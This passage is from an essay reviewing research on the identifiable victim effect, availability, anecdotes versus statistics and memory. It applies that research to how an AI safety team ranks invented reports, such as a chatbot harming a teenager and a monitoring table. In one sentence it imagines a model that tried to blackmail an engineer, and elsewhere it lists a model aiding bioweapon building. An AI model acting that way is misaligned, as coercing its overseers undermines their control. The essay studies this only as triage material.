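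According to *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, participants in one of these experiments, which used hypothetical donations, offered over 75% more to a single child when they knew the child's name and age and had seen a picture. Kogut and Ritov argued that a reader can form a coherent impression of one person but not of a group. If they are right, adding seven more teenagers to Daniel's report would weaken its emotional pull even though it would strengthen the evidence.

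The preference for the single child appeared only among people who saw one option, a limit that matters for triage. When people could give to the child, the group or both, they gave similar amounts to each.

### Later tests of the effect

Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects from this literature and found an average correlation of *r* = 0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1. At that size, a random reader of an appeal about one identified victim would give more than a random reader of one about many anonymous victims about 53 times in 100. The effect was most reliable when the victim was a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need.

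Even that small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than those that don't. When Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected the same set of studies for this publication bias, the average fell to *r* = 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. The three largest studies in the set had found almost no effect even before the correction.

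Corrections of this kind are not always reliable. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychological findings that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication planned in advance. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and three standard corrections did not meaningfully close the gap. Dividing by three would reduce Lee and Feeley's already tiny figure to an *r* of about 0.02, and the average effect of vividness on attitudes, which Blondé and Girandola put at *d* = 0.31, to about 0.1.

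New experiments are therefore better evidence than any correction. Maier, Wong and Feldman ran a preregistered version of the Rokia study. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their experiment as a failed replication in its *Sympathy and callousness* entry. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the margin of error was about 0.3%, or an *r* of roughly 0.055. This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, in which identification explained about 6%, but the experiment alone can't rule out Lee and Feeley's *r* of 0.05.

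Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with one or eight sick children on 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 passed the checks for inclusion. The original had about 120 participants. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a difference, and a single identified child had no special effect. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* entry also lists this replication as a failure. Participants offered somewhat less to identified children with Russian names than to identified American children, so the experiment could detect fairly small differences.

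Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, suggest why the Rokia study may have misled people. Only Rokia's letter had a photograph and explained how the money would help. It also told a story about a child, while the comparison letter listed facts in bullet points and included adults. Any of these differences could have raised donations. Hart and colleagues wrote two matching appeals, one about "Rokia" and the other about "girls across the East African country of Kenya", and showed them to 1,085 people with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Donations did not differ significantly. This is close to the rewriting test for distortion, because the two versions describe the same need in nearly the same words.

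The older view still appears in *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether language models can spot triggers of bias in news stories. *BAIT* defines the effect as a "far stronger emotional response and call to action" for a single named victim.

### The case for the defence

Many of the studies that failed to find the effect used hypothetical donations, which may have hidden it. Giving away imaginary money costs nothing, so nearly everyone may be generous, leaving little room for a difference. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, the average offer was about $3 out of a possible $5, and more than a third of participants in one condition offered the maximum. But the experiment they were repeating also used hypothetical donations, so this can't be the whole reason the replication failed.

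Studies with real money have not supported the effect either. In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2024) had participants choose between keeping 60 pence while a child in need got 10, and splitting the money so that each got 50. In their first study, 93% chose the even split when the child had already been selected and 92% when the selection was still to come. With so many choosing the even split, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A second study added the child's name, age, nationality and photograph, and identified children again got no more than unidentified ones. Hart and colleagues also cite a direct-mail campaign by Lesner and Rasmussen in which letters about an identifiable victim did no better than letters with statistics.

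Another reply is that the images were too weak. Majumder and colleagues used slightly distorted photographs of the children, and a picture without a name may not make anyone feel they know the child. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, tested this by gradually strengthening the material. Their first study added a photograph of a girl to an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. The next gave her a name, Laura, and a paragraph about her family. They then asked readers to picture the child, since *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* had found that identification increased giving through mental images and the sympathy that follows them. None of this raised donations. A further study used an appeal about childhood cancer that had produced the effect in earlier research, but people offered less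 after reading the parents' personal letter than after reading about the hospital's work.

Readers generally reported more distress or sympathy when the appeal identified a child, so dull pictures are unlikely to explain the null results on donations. Moche and colleagues conclude that identification reliably affects emotion but not giving. Even the effect on emotion is uncertain, because neither Hart and colleagues nor Majumder and colleagues found that a single identified victim increased distress.

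The participants have also changed. Kogut and Ritov studied students in Israel, whereas most later participants were adults paid to fill in online surveys, who may care more about finishing the survey than about helping a child they don't know. Moche and colleagues raise this possibility, and also mention that some real identified victims have attracted enormous help. Such cases are weak evidence about identification itself, because publicity could also explain the help. Jessica's rescue was on television for days, and nobody knows how much equal coverage of a hundred anonymous children would have raised. The effect may be real but depend on a particular audience and photograph, in which case a safety team would have little reason to expect it when triaging its own findings.

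### Why large numbers feel small

People may also undervalue large numbers of victims even when they aren't comparing them with a single victim. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value an action only a little more when it helps many times more people or animals. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* gives a well-known example. Three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their answers averaged $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

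Psychophysical numbing is one explanation. In a lit room, one more candle makes less difference than it would in the dark, and people may respond to numbers of victims in the same way. Dickert (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describes a model in which each life saved is worth less than the one before it, and in which people attend more to the proportion saved than to the number. A simple way to write the first part is

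$$V(n) = n^{a}$$

where *V* is the value someone places on saving *n* lives. If *a* is 1, the thousandth life counts as much as the first. The further *a* falls below 1, the less the later lives add. In the bird example, a hundredfold increase raised the payment by a tenth, which implies an *a* of about 0.02.

These findings could hold even if the identifiable victim effect doesn't exist, and the failed replications show signs of both. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, participants offered no more for eight dying children than for one. Moche and colleagues varied the number of poor children at the kindergarten, and average offers were $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200. The difference was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it gives an *a* of about 0.28. When participants first said what they would give to just one of the children, or to five of them, the averages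 were $63 for 20 children and $204 for 200, which gives an *a* of about 0.5. Moche and colleagues found no robust evidence for the stronger claim that compassion declines as the number of victims rises.

Even slight numbing would reverse the order of the two invented safety reports. Daniel's case scored 90 and the monitoring table 150 when every person counted equally. If the team's sense of scale followed the formula with an *a* of 0.9, the 200 users in Daniel's case would count as about 118 and the million in the table as about 251,000. Daniel's case would then score 53 and the table 38. Daniel's case would rank first for any *a* below about 0.94.

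Donations probably exaggerate the problem. Someone with $50 to spare can't give ten times as much when there are ten times as many children, and may think of the gift as supporting a cause rather than as paying for each life. But a triager who goes by feel could easily fall short of 0.94. This error doesn't depend on storytelling. Rewriting Daniel's report as an engineer's memo wouldn't fix it, because it comes from how the reader takes in the number in the other report.

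### From small gifts to safety reports

The donors in these experiments could give away a few dollars, real or imaginary, or keep them. A safety team has a fixed number of staff days and must use them on something. When a lesson cut giving to Rokia, the donors kept the money. If a similar lesson made a team less eager to work on Daniel's case, the days would go to another finding, perhaps the monitoring table. So even if understanding the effect makes donors more callous, it need not make triage more callous.

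The effect of an identified victim also depends on whether people see one report or several. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, distinguishes separate evaluation, where each person judges one option, from joint evaluation, where they see the options together, and from forced choice. Moche and colleagues report that the preference for a single identified victim appears mostly in separate evaluation, and that people who see both options typically prefer to help more individuals. Allocating staff is usually a joint evaluation or a forced choice, but reports are often scored separately. If an analyst rates Daniel's report on Monday and the monitoring table on Thursday, the ranking may depend on two scores that nobody compared.

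A story about one person can also lower support for action. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which people supported welfare less after a story about one poor person than after statistics on poverty. Other studies they review suggest this happens because readers may hold the individual responsible. A triager might decide that Daniel should have stopped using the chatbot or that his parents should have noticed. Hart and colleagues did not find this reversal in their own experiments, so it is no more dependable than the tendency of a single victim's story to raise support.

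The donation results give little reason to think that a name and a photograph alone would raise a finding's priority. An effect of *r* = 0.05 would reorder only findings that were already almost tied, and the corrected estimate is close to zero. But a triager's severity rating may be more like the emotion ratings in these experiments than the donations. In the cancer study by Moche and colleagues, people who went through the standard procedure rated their distress at 4.28 on a scale from 0 to 6 after the parents' letter and 3.82 after the description of the hospital (*d* of about 0.3), although the letter reduced donations in that study. An analyst who judges harm per person partly by how upsetting a report is could therefore score Daniel's case too high, even if the same story would not lead the analyst to donate more.

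## Do stories outweigh statistics, and do they last longer?

A story can raise a finding's priority by making the harm seem more common or likely, even if no one feels pity. Psychologists usually explain this effect with the availability heuristic.

### How availability works

Someone who uses the availability heuristic judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman found that people are good at judging that ease, and that the errors come from treating it as a sign of frequency. In one experiment, 42 people had seven seconds to look at nine letters and estimate how many words they could build from them in two minutes. Across sixteen sets of letters, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people produced.

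Tversky and Kahneman played recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. These results fit well with the idea that listeners judged the lists by the names they could remember. However, different people did the recalling and the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular listener did this.

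Another pair of experiments comes closer to triage, because it presented one problem in two forms. One was a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O. People estimated what share of the paths from top to bottom, taking one symbol per row, would contain six Xs, five Xs and one O, and so on. Paths with one O are the most common, at about 40%, against 33% for paths with none. But 54 of 73 people thought all-X paths were more common, presumably because those are easier to trace. The other form described six players drawing cards from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards were marked X. The mathematics is the same, but 71 of 82 people now correctly gave the larger share to five Xs and one O. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people rely on availability when a problem draws attention to individual instances, and less so when it states the overall proportion. Daniel's report describes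 an individual instance, while the monitoring table states a proportion.

Availability may also make two things seem to go together more often than they do. Tversky and Kahneman discuss experiments by Loren Chapman, who showed people pairs of words and told them beforehand that they would have to report how often each pair had appeared. All the pairs appeared equally often, but people remembered seeing "lion" with "tiger" more often than "lion" with "eggs". A triager who already associates chatbots with lonely teenagers could similarly overcount such cases.

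Trying harder may not help. When Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accuracy in their experiment on the positions of letters in words, the answers were no better.

### Dramatic deaths

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked participants, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were about equally common. Their estimates were too high for tornadoes, floods and homicide, and too low for asthma, diabetes and stroke.

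Newspaper coverage seemed a likely source of these biases. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues analysed reported homicide 9.6 times as often. They suggested that people had heard too much about some causes of death, or found them easier to remember or imagine. Participants told to avoid these biases could not correct for them.

The study has been a textbook illustration of availability for decades, but its best-known conclusion has not held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the original team never ran a statistical test of whether people misjudged dramatic causes differently from undramatic ones. Pachur ran one on the 1978 data and on two later data sets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants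 of 1978 reliably overestimated them, and the pooled data favoured the view that people have no such bias. The samples are small, and Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, which can miss subtler errors.

Pachur's further analyses suggest that people judge these risks by the deaths they know of among family, friends and acquaintances, and give less weight to cases from the news. If so, a month of headlines about teenagers and chatbots may not inflate a triager's estimate of how many users are in Daniel's position. The letters and transcripts that triagers read at work are harder to classify because they may feel more like first-hand experience than news, but the families who write in are not a representative sample of users.

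Pachur's result does not affect the 1978 study's other finding, that people overestimate rare harms and underestimate common ones. If triagers do the same, they will tend to rank unusual catastrophes too high and widespread everyday harms too low, even when reports describe both plainly.

### Anecdotes against statistics

By the early 1980s, many psychologists assumed that vivid information was more persuasive. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the published experiments in 1982 and found little support for a general effect. Concrete wording and pictures mostly made no difference. Case histories were somewhat more persuasive than statistics, but that comparison changes the evidence as well as the vividness.

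Later work softened the earlier conclusion but did not overturn it. In 2016, Blondé and Girandola calculated an average effect of *d* = 0.31, which is small enough that an experiment with thirty or forty people in each group would usually miss it. A reviewer who counted significant results in 1982 could easily have concluded that there was no effect.

The same difficulty affects newer studies. In *When and why do people act on flawed science*, Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021) gave 87 students two invented news articles about obviously flawed research. One claimed that exercising while studying helps people learn a language, and the other that a tidy classroom raises test scores. Each student read one article with an anecdote about a schoolchild and the other with neutral text of similar length. On a five-point scale, the students rated articles with an anecdote 3.29 for persuasiveness and those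 without 2.93. Their willingness to use the method was almost the same with an anecdote (3.62) and without (3.60). None of the differences was statistically significant, but the gap in persuasiveness is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment hardly contradicts Blondé and Girandola.

The students' prior beliefs had a clearer effect. They rated the evidence for tidy classrooms as weaker than the evidence for exercise, but said they were more likely to tidy the classroom than to add exercise. Michal and colleagues traced this to plausibility, and a second experiment with other teaching methods showed the same pattern. A safety team that has long expected chatbots to harm teenagers might therefore act on a report with weak evidence of such harm, with or without a moving story.

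Whether an anecdote is more persuasive than a statistic seems to depend on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive when readers were likely to be emotionally engaged, such as when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome affected the readers themselves. Statistics were more persuasive under the opposite conditions.

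Most safety findings concern other people, which favours statistics, but the most important ones involve severe threats and many involve health, both of which favour stories. The table applies these conditions to the two invented reports and to two possible findings about catastrophic risk. The last column is a guess because the conditions often conflict.

| Finding | Severe threat? | About health? | Affects the triager? | More persuasive form |
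|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's case | Yes | Yes | No | Probably an anecdote |
| Monitoring table | No | Yes | No | Probably a statistic |
| A model can help someone build a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Possibly | An anecdote |
| Someone has stolen a model's weights | Yes | No | Possibly | Unclear |

On this reading, the monitoring finding may lose little by being presented as a table. The biological weapon case is harder, because an anecdote would suit it best but there is no victim to write about. Anyone writing it up would have to use a scenario or a demonstration, and readers may not respond to either as they would to a true story.

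Two cautions apply to the prediction. Persuasion experiments usually measure how far a message changes someone's view of a single claim, whereas a triager has to choose between findings. Most of these comparisons would also fail the rewriting test. Freling and colleagues' result helps a writer judge which kind of evidence is likely to persuade, but it shows less about whether a persuaded reader made a mistake.

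### What remains after a day

In all the studies described so far, people answered soon after reading, but triage often takes longer. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how the effects of a story and a statistic change overnight. Their main experiment, described in full in a 2022 draft, used 984 members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys.

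Each participant considered three invented products, such as a restaurant or a video game, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. They knew beforehand that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%. For one product, they then got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a story, made up of a single review and six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man named Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter and left vowing never to return. For the third product, they got no information. Accurate estimates earned them a chance to win $30, and they knew that the information would matter again the next day.

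The first column of the table shows how many percentage points the information moved their estimates in the direction the evidence supported. The second shows how much of that shift remained a day later.

| | Same day | Next day | Correctly recalled the type of information and whether it was good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

The statistic was the better evidence and had the larger effect at first, and both effects were close to what the evidence justified. By the next day, the statistic had lost 73% of its effect and the story 32%. Participants did not overreact to the story at any point. When Graeber and colleagues asked them to write down whatever they remembered, only 7% repeated the statistic correctly, while 45% mentioned some detail of the story. Statistics with bad news also faded faster than those with good news, which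 would be a problem for a monitoring table that reports harms.

Their explanation is about retrieval. Everything a person reads leaves a trace in memory, and a question acts as a cue that calls up one of the traces. Traces that resemble the one the person wants compete with it, which psychologists call interference. In a simplified form of the model, the chance of retrieving the right trace is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

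where each *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the right trace and one of the *n* others. One table of percentages looks much like another, so its values of *s* are high. A story about Justin's sushi has features that nothing else shares.

Suppose that *s* is 0.5 for a statistic and 0.1 for a story, which are invented values. With nothing else in memory, a person would always retrieve either one. With five competing items, the chance falls to 29% for the statistic and 67% for the story. With 29 items, it falls to 6% and 26%. In a long queue, a person would usually fail to retrieve even the story, but would be about four times as likely to retrieve it as the statistic. The full model adds some chance of remembering the exact figure regardless of competition.

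Graeber and colleagues tested the idea by varying the number of products people considered, again with participants from Prolific. With one product, the gap between stories and statistics almost disappeared. It widened with three products and again with six, mainly because people forgot the statistics. In another experiment, everyone read a favourable story about a bar's decor and unfavourable stories about a restaurant and a café. When the other two stories were about food and service, 47% of participants remembered the bar correctly the next day. When all three were about decor, only 37% did, and the bar story had almost no remaining effect on their estimates.

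Invented detail also improved recall. Some participants who received a statistic, or a single rating without any text, had to imagine and write down what a typical review might say. This gave them no new evidence and did not noticeably change their first estimates, but it raised correct recall the next day from 33% to 43%.

Emotion seems to be a small part of the explanation. Stories whose details neither praised nor criticised the product were less memorable than the others, but people still recalled them 49% of the time, far more often than statistics. The published article also reports that people recall a story better when its content resembles the question that prompts them. The 2022 draft had only weak evidence for this.

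### Reading on Monday, ranking on Tuesday

Suppose the safety team reads both invented reports on Monday and ranks them from memory at a meeting on Tuesday. How much the team forgets depends on what it believed before reading, so suppose also that it would have given a typical complaint like Daniel's a 0.5 probability of being real, and a typical blip in the monitoring data 0.05. The reports raised these to 0.9 and 0.2.

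If the team forgets at the same rate as the participants, 68% of the first increase remains on Tuesday, and 27% of the second. The probability for Daniel's case is then about 0.77 and the probability for the monitoring table about 0.09. With everything else in the benchmark unchanged, the scores become:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's case | 90 | 77 |
| Monitoring table | 150 | 68 |

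Daniel's case now goes first, even though the team takes it less seriously than it did on Monday. Nobody exaggerated, and a reviewer looking for signs of undue sympathy would find none.

These averages combine two different outcomes. Participants who correctly recalled what kind of information they had seen kept nearly all of their original change in belief, while those who didn't returned almost to where they had started. A triager would therefore tend either to remember the table and score it at 150 or to forget it and score it at about 38, so the order of the queue might depend on who was at the meeting.

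The calculation probably overstates the problem for a team that works from written records. A triager who scores each report while reading it, or rereads the table before the meeting, relies little on memory. Safety staff also care more about their findings than people in a nine-minute survey care about an imaginary restaurant, so they may remember them better. Memory matters more in a corridor conversation, or when an executive who heard about ten findings last week has to decide this week which of them needs engineers. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, Graeber and colleagues write that statistics persuade best just before the audience acts, and stories when there is a delay.

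Stories about sympathetic victims aren't always the most memorable, either. Daniel's report may be memorable when it is the only one of its kind, but if the team receives forty letters about unhappy teenagers, they will be hard to tell apart in memory, as the stories about decor were. A strange story about a model that tried to blackmail an engineer would then stand out. Findings about catastrophic risks are harder to remember when they arrive as one more success rate in a long list of test results.

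### When the story turns out to be irrelevant

Some reports turn out to be wrong. An engineer might discover that Daniel was using a different company's chatbot, and then his story should no longer affect the team's ranking. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied a similar situation in seven experiments with about 6,750 people, all recruited through Prolific.

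Participants estimated what share of analysts had a favourable opinion of an invented company, again starting from 50%. They then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. Half of the time, the analyst also explained it in a paragraph, for example by praising the company's leaders at length. Participants knew there was an even chance that the verdict concerned some other company. After making an estimate, they learned whether it did and could revise their estimate.

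When the verdict turned out to be about another company, the correct estimate was 50% again. People who had seen only the verdict gave estimates that were still shifted 1.3 percentage points toward it, on average. For people who had also read or watched the explanatory story, the shift was 4.2 points. It was somewhat larger for videos than for text, but the difference could have been due to chance. Four further versions of the experiment changed how or when people learned that the verdict was irrelevant. In these, the remaining shift was about a point or less with the verdict alone and between 2.3 and 4.3 points with the story. The story affected estimates even when participants knew before seeing it that it was about another company.

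Musolff and colleagues suggest that the story makes people picture companies like the one it describes. If the story is favourable, good companies come to mind, and the person's starting point rises before they weigh the analyst's verdict. When they learn that the verdict is irrelevant, they take back what they had added for it but don't notice that the starting point has moved. In line with this, participants reported more vivid mental images after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant verdicts. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice also followed the direction of the story more closely.

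Many participants knew the story had influenced them but did not fully correct for it. Those who said they had not used the story still gave estimates that were about one point off. People were more confident after stories than after bare verdicts, particularly when their estimates were further from 50%.

After a correction, a story made of neutral facts, such as where the company has offices and how it charges its clients, had a remaining effect only 0.9 points larger than that of the bare verdict. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error extends to 2.4 points, the same as the estimate for ordinary written stories. The neutral version may therefore have a smaller effect or none. Together with the memory experiments, this suggests that a story's details make it easier to recall, while its praise or blame persists after a correction.

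The "number" in these experiments was a single opinion, so the results do not show how people respond when someone withdraws a table based on a million users. The correction also came within minutes, and Musolff and colleagues did not test a longer delay. A triager who hears on Friday that Monday's story was irrelevant may have forgotten the correction by the following week but still remember the story, so the effect that remains after a correction could be larger.

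A leftover shift of a few percentage points would hardly matter in Daniel's case. Each percentage point of probability adds one point to his score, so a shift of about four would leave a withdrawn report with a score of 4, against 150 for the monitoring table. A similar shift could matter much more for a catastrophic risk. If a team put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and a discredited account of a near miss left that estimate three percentage points higher, both the estimate and the priority would be about thirty times too large. But the participants started from 50%, where a shift of three points is slight, and the shift may well be smaller when the starting estimate is close to zero.

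## Do politicians, officials and doctors resist anecdotes?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public paid to fill in surveys. People who sort cases for a living might be harder to sway with an anecdote, because they have practice and usually some training, and may have to answer for a bad decision. The best evidence comes from politicians, who face more problems than they can act on, and from doctors, whose decisions end up in hospital records.

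### Jorge and the local hospital

In *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, Cruz (2025) surveyed about 300 elected officials in Chile, most of them local politicians. In the first of three preregistered experiments, the officials read about Jorge, who had just received treatment at his local public hospital. Half read that the staff had treated him badly and he would never go back, then that about 1% of users complain. The other half read that his experience had been excellent, then that about 20% of users complain. Everyone rated the hospital from 1 to 10.

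The hospital with 1% of complaints got an average of 4.3, and the one with 20% got 6.8. Officials who went by the numbers would have scored the first hospital higher, since one patient's experience adds almost nothing to a figure that covers all patients. The paper's regression results imply a *d* of about 1, roughly three times the average effect of vividness that Blondé and Girandola found.

The second experiment tested memory. At the start of the survey, officials read either about a man named Juan who had a bad experience with the tax agency, or about the percentage of the agency's users who complain. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down whatever they remembered about "a public service", with no hint about which one. Coders scored the answers 0 for nothing relevant, 1 for a vague memory and 2 for a specific one. Officials who read the story averaged 0.79, and those who read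 the statistic averaged 0.59. An official could score 2 without giving the figure, by writing that the tax agency had reported a percentage of bad experiences, so the gap isn't just due to people forgetting a number. The gap is modest, though (*d* of about 0.25), and neither group remembered much.

In the third experiment, the officials chose which of two newspaper articles they would read, one about wildfires and one about droughts. One headline quoted people affected and the other described the problem in general terms, and Cruz swapped the styles between groups. The drought article was chosen by 79% of one group and 86% of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such a strong preference for the drought article left little room for the headline style to affect the choice. The officials were also choosing what they would personally read, which may differ from what they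 would take up at work.

Cruz repeated the hospital experiment with 1,325 Chilean citizens. Politicians and citizens gave similar ratings after the good story. After the bad one, politicians rated the hospital 4.3, citizens 4.8 and citizens with higher education 5.0. Politicians therefore showed no more resistance to the anecdotes than citizens did, and the bad one may have influenced them slightly more, although Cruz did not plan this comparison in advance. The effect was about as large among more experienced politicians as among the rest, but the margin of error is about 1.2 rating points either way, so experience might help somewhat.

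### Outweighing a statistic or ignoring it

Let *S* be the number of rating points that a good story adds compared with a bad one, and *T* the number that a 1% complaint rate adds compared with a 20% rate. Each group got one piece of good news and one piece of bad news, so the experiment measured only the difference between the two effects:

$$S - T = 2.5$$

If the complaint rate had no influence, *T* is 0 and *S* is 2.5. But *T* could also be 2 and *S* 4.5, in which case the officials took the complaint rate seriously and the story outweighed it. Cruz writes that politicians "consistently ignore statistical information", but the experiment can't show this. Elsewhere, Cruz accepts that the result applies only when a story and a statistic conflict, and explains that too few responses were expected to allow more groups. Two more groups, one given only good news and one only bad, would have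 made it possible to measure *S* and *T* separately.

The figures may also have struck officials as unremarkable. On average, about 17% of patients in Chile's municipal health services are dissatisfied with their treatment, so an official who knew the sector might have thought 20% was ordinary. The hospital reported the numbers, and some officials may have distrusted them for that reason. Either reaction would weaken the statistic's effect for reasons unrelated to storytelling. The story also always came before the statistic.

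Only 11% to 13% of the politicians Cruz contacted took part. Women and left-wing politicians were overrepresented, and 93% of the sample held local office. Participants gave their ratings immediately, without the staff and briefing papers they would have at work, and Cruz warns that the effects may be smaller in practice.

### Do stories get officials to act?

In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested whether personal stories would persuade officials to attend a ten-minute online briefing on how policies affect women and men differently. A women's council in Canada's Northwest Territories emailed invitations to 263 elected officials and policy advisers. For 133 of them, chosen at random, the invitation included the stories of two women. Four of these people attended (3.0%), compared with 10 of the 130 who got no stories (7.7%). The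 researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the stories would increase attendance. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = .09).

The lower attendance in the story group does not show that the stories put people off. In each group, 14 people accepted the invitation, but only 4 of them attended in the story group, compared with 10 in the other. Floods and local elections kept several officials in the story group busy during those weeks. The stories also made the email longer and pushed the note about alternative dates further down. When the council telephoned people who had not replied, they most often said that they couldn't make the date and didn't know there were others, and some mentioned the hunting season.

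Acceptances probably reflect the stories' appeal better than attendance does, and the rates were almost identical, at 10.5% with stories and 10.8% without. The margin of error on that difference is more than seven percentage points either way. Bochon and colleagues found no sign that stories help, but their trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Statistics don't reliably produce action either. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 US state legislators about child maltreatment. In the first round, legislative offices opened 22.8% of the emails that gave the problem's cost and frequency in their own state, 14.8% of those that gave only its frequency in the state, and 18.5% of those with national data. The cost figures did not increase clicks through to the policy brief. The difference in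 opening rates is also uncertain, because it was no longer significant in models that accounted for the random assignment of whole states rather than individual legislators.

### Can officials recognise weak evidence?

An anecdote is a sample of one, often someone who took the trouble to complain, so it is weak evidence of how common a problem is. Officials who know how to discount poor samples should have some defence against anecdotes.

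*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise estimates, correlations, and samples made up of whoever was easiest to reach, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did. More professionalised politicians were no better at telling the two apart. The experiments did not test personal stories, but the result for large effects suggests that unreliable anecdotes could sway officials, because the anecdotes that reach them tend to describe dramatic harm.

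A smaller American experiment was more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials either strong or weak evidence for policies such as rent control and cash assistance. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdotal report, such as a local news story about one cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

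The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Chilean one. The American officials never had to weigh a story against a statistic that pointed the other way. Their anecdotal evidence was a news report on whether a programme works, which is probably less affecting than a patient who swears never to return to a hospital. Officials may well discount an anecdote offered as proof that a policy works, yet let one influence their overall impression of a service. Scoring a safety finding involves both kinds of judgement, because an analyst has to decide whether the chatbot caused Daniel's illness and how bad the harm was.

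Crawfurd, Hares and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding education policy preferences*, interviewed 931 senior education officials in 35 low- and middle-income countries. The officials gave no extra weight to randomised trials as such, but they paid more attention to larger samples and to studies from places like their own. Respect for sample size should make anecdotes less persuasive, though a preference for familiar settings could make an anecdote more persuasive if it comes from a user of the triager's own product.

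Crawfurd and colleagues also found an error that had nothing to do with stories. On average, the officials thought that 47% of ten-year-olds in their country could read, but the World Bank's test-based estimate was 23%. Their beliefs about more visible matters, such as school enrolment and government spending, were much more accurate. Officials who gave lower estimates of reading levels also tended to favour spending more on basic skills. Poor reading is a diffuse harm, like the one in the monitoring table. If triagers also underestimate diffuse harms, they could rank them too low even when no vivid case is competing for attention.

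### Does having to answer for a decision help?

Responsibility might make people more careful, but it can also give them a position to defend. *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, another Good Authority article, describes experiments in which Danish politicians relied more heavily on their views when given more evidence against them. About 1,000 Danish citizens responded in roughly the same way.

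In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians and members of the public to write an argument for their answer. This reduced the influence of prior attitudes among the public but increased it among politicians. One possible reason is that voters and allies punish politicians who seem inconsistent, so a politician who has to explain a judgement looks for reasons to stand by it.

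These experiments were about political beliefs rather than anecdotes, and most safety analysts don't need voters' approval. An executive who has publicly promised that a product is safe for teenagers is closer to the politicians' position. If asked to justify the ranking of Daniel's case, that executive might give a better-argued version of what the company has already said.

Training looks more promising. In *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer randomly assigned local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to a half-day course on using evidence or a placebo course. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and made them want more evidence. The politicians had all volunteered, so less interested colleagues might gain less. Better statistical literacy also doesn't guarantee better decisions, since the experiments with 3,500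 politicians found that it doesn't necessarily change what persuades people.

### Doctors after a memorable patient

*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined hospital records of 416,720 emergency visits by patients who were short of breath. The patients saw 7,370 doctors at 104 US hospitals for military veterans. Doctors tested for pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs that can cause breathlessness, in 9.0% of these visits. In the ten days after diagnosing a clot, doctors tested later patients more often, by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

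Ly compared each doctor's testing before and after the diagnosis, and the mix of patients did not noticeably change. Two checks suggest that the effect was specific to clots. Doctors who had just diagnosed a collapsed lung did not test for clots more often, and doctors who had just diagnosed a clot did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. In the following 50 days, Ly found no significant increase in clot testing, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared.

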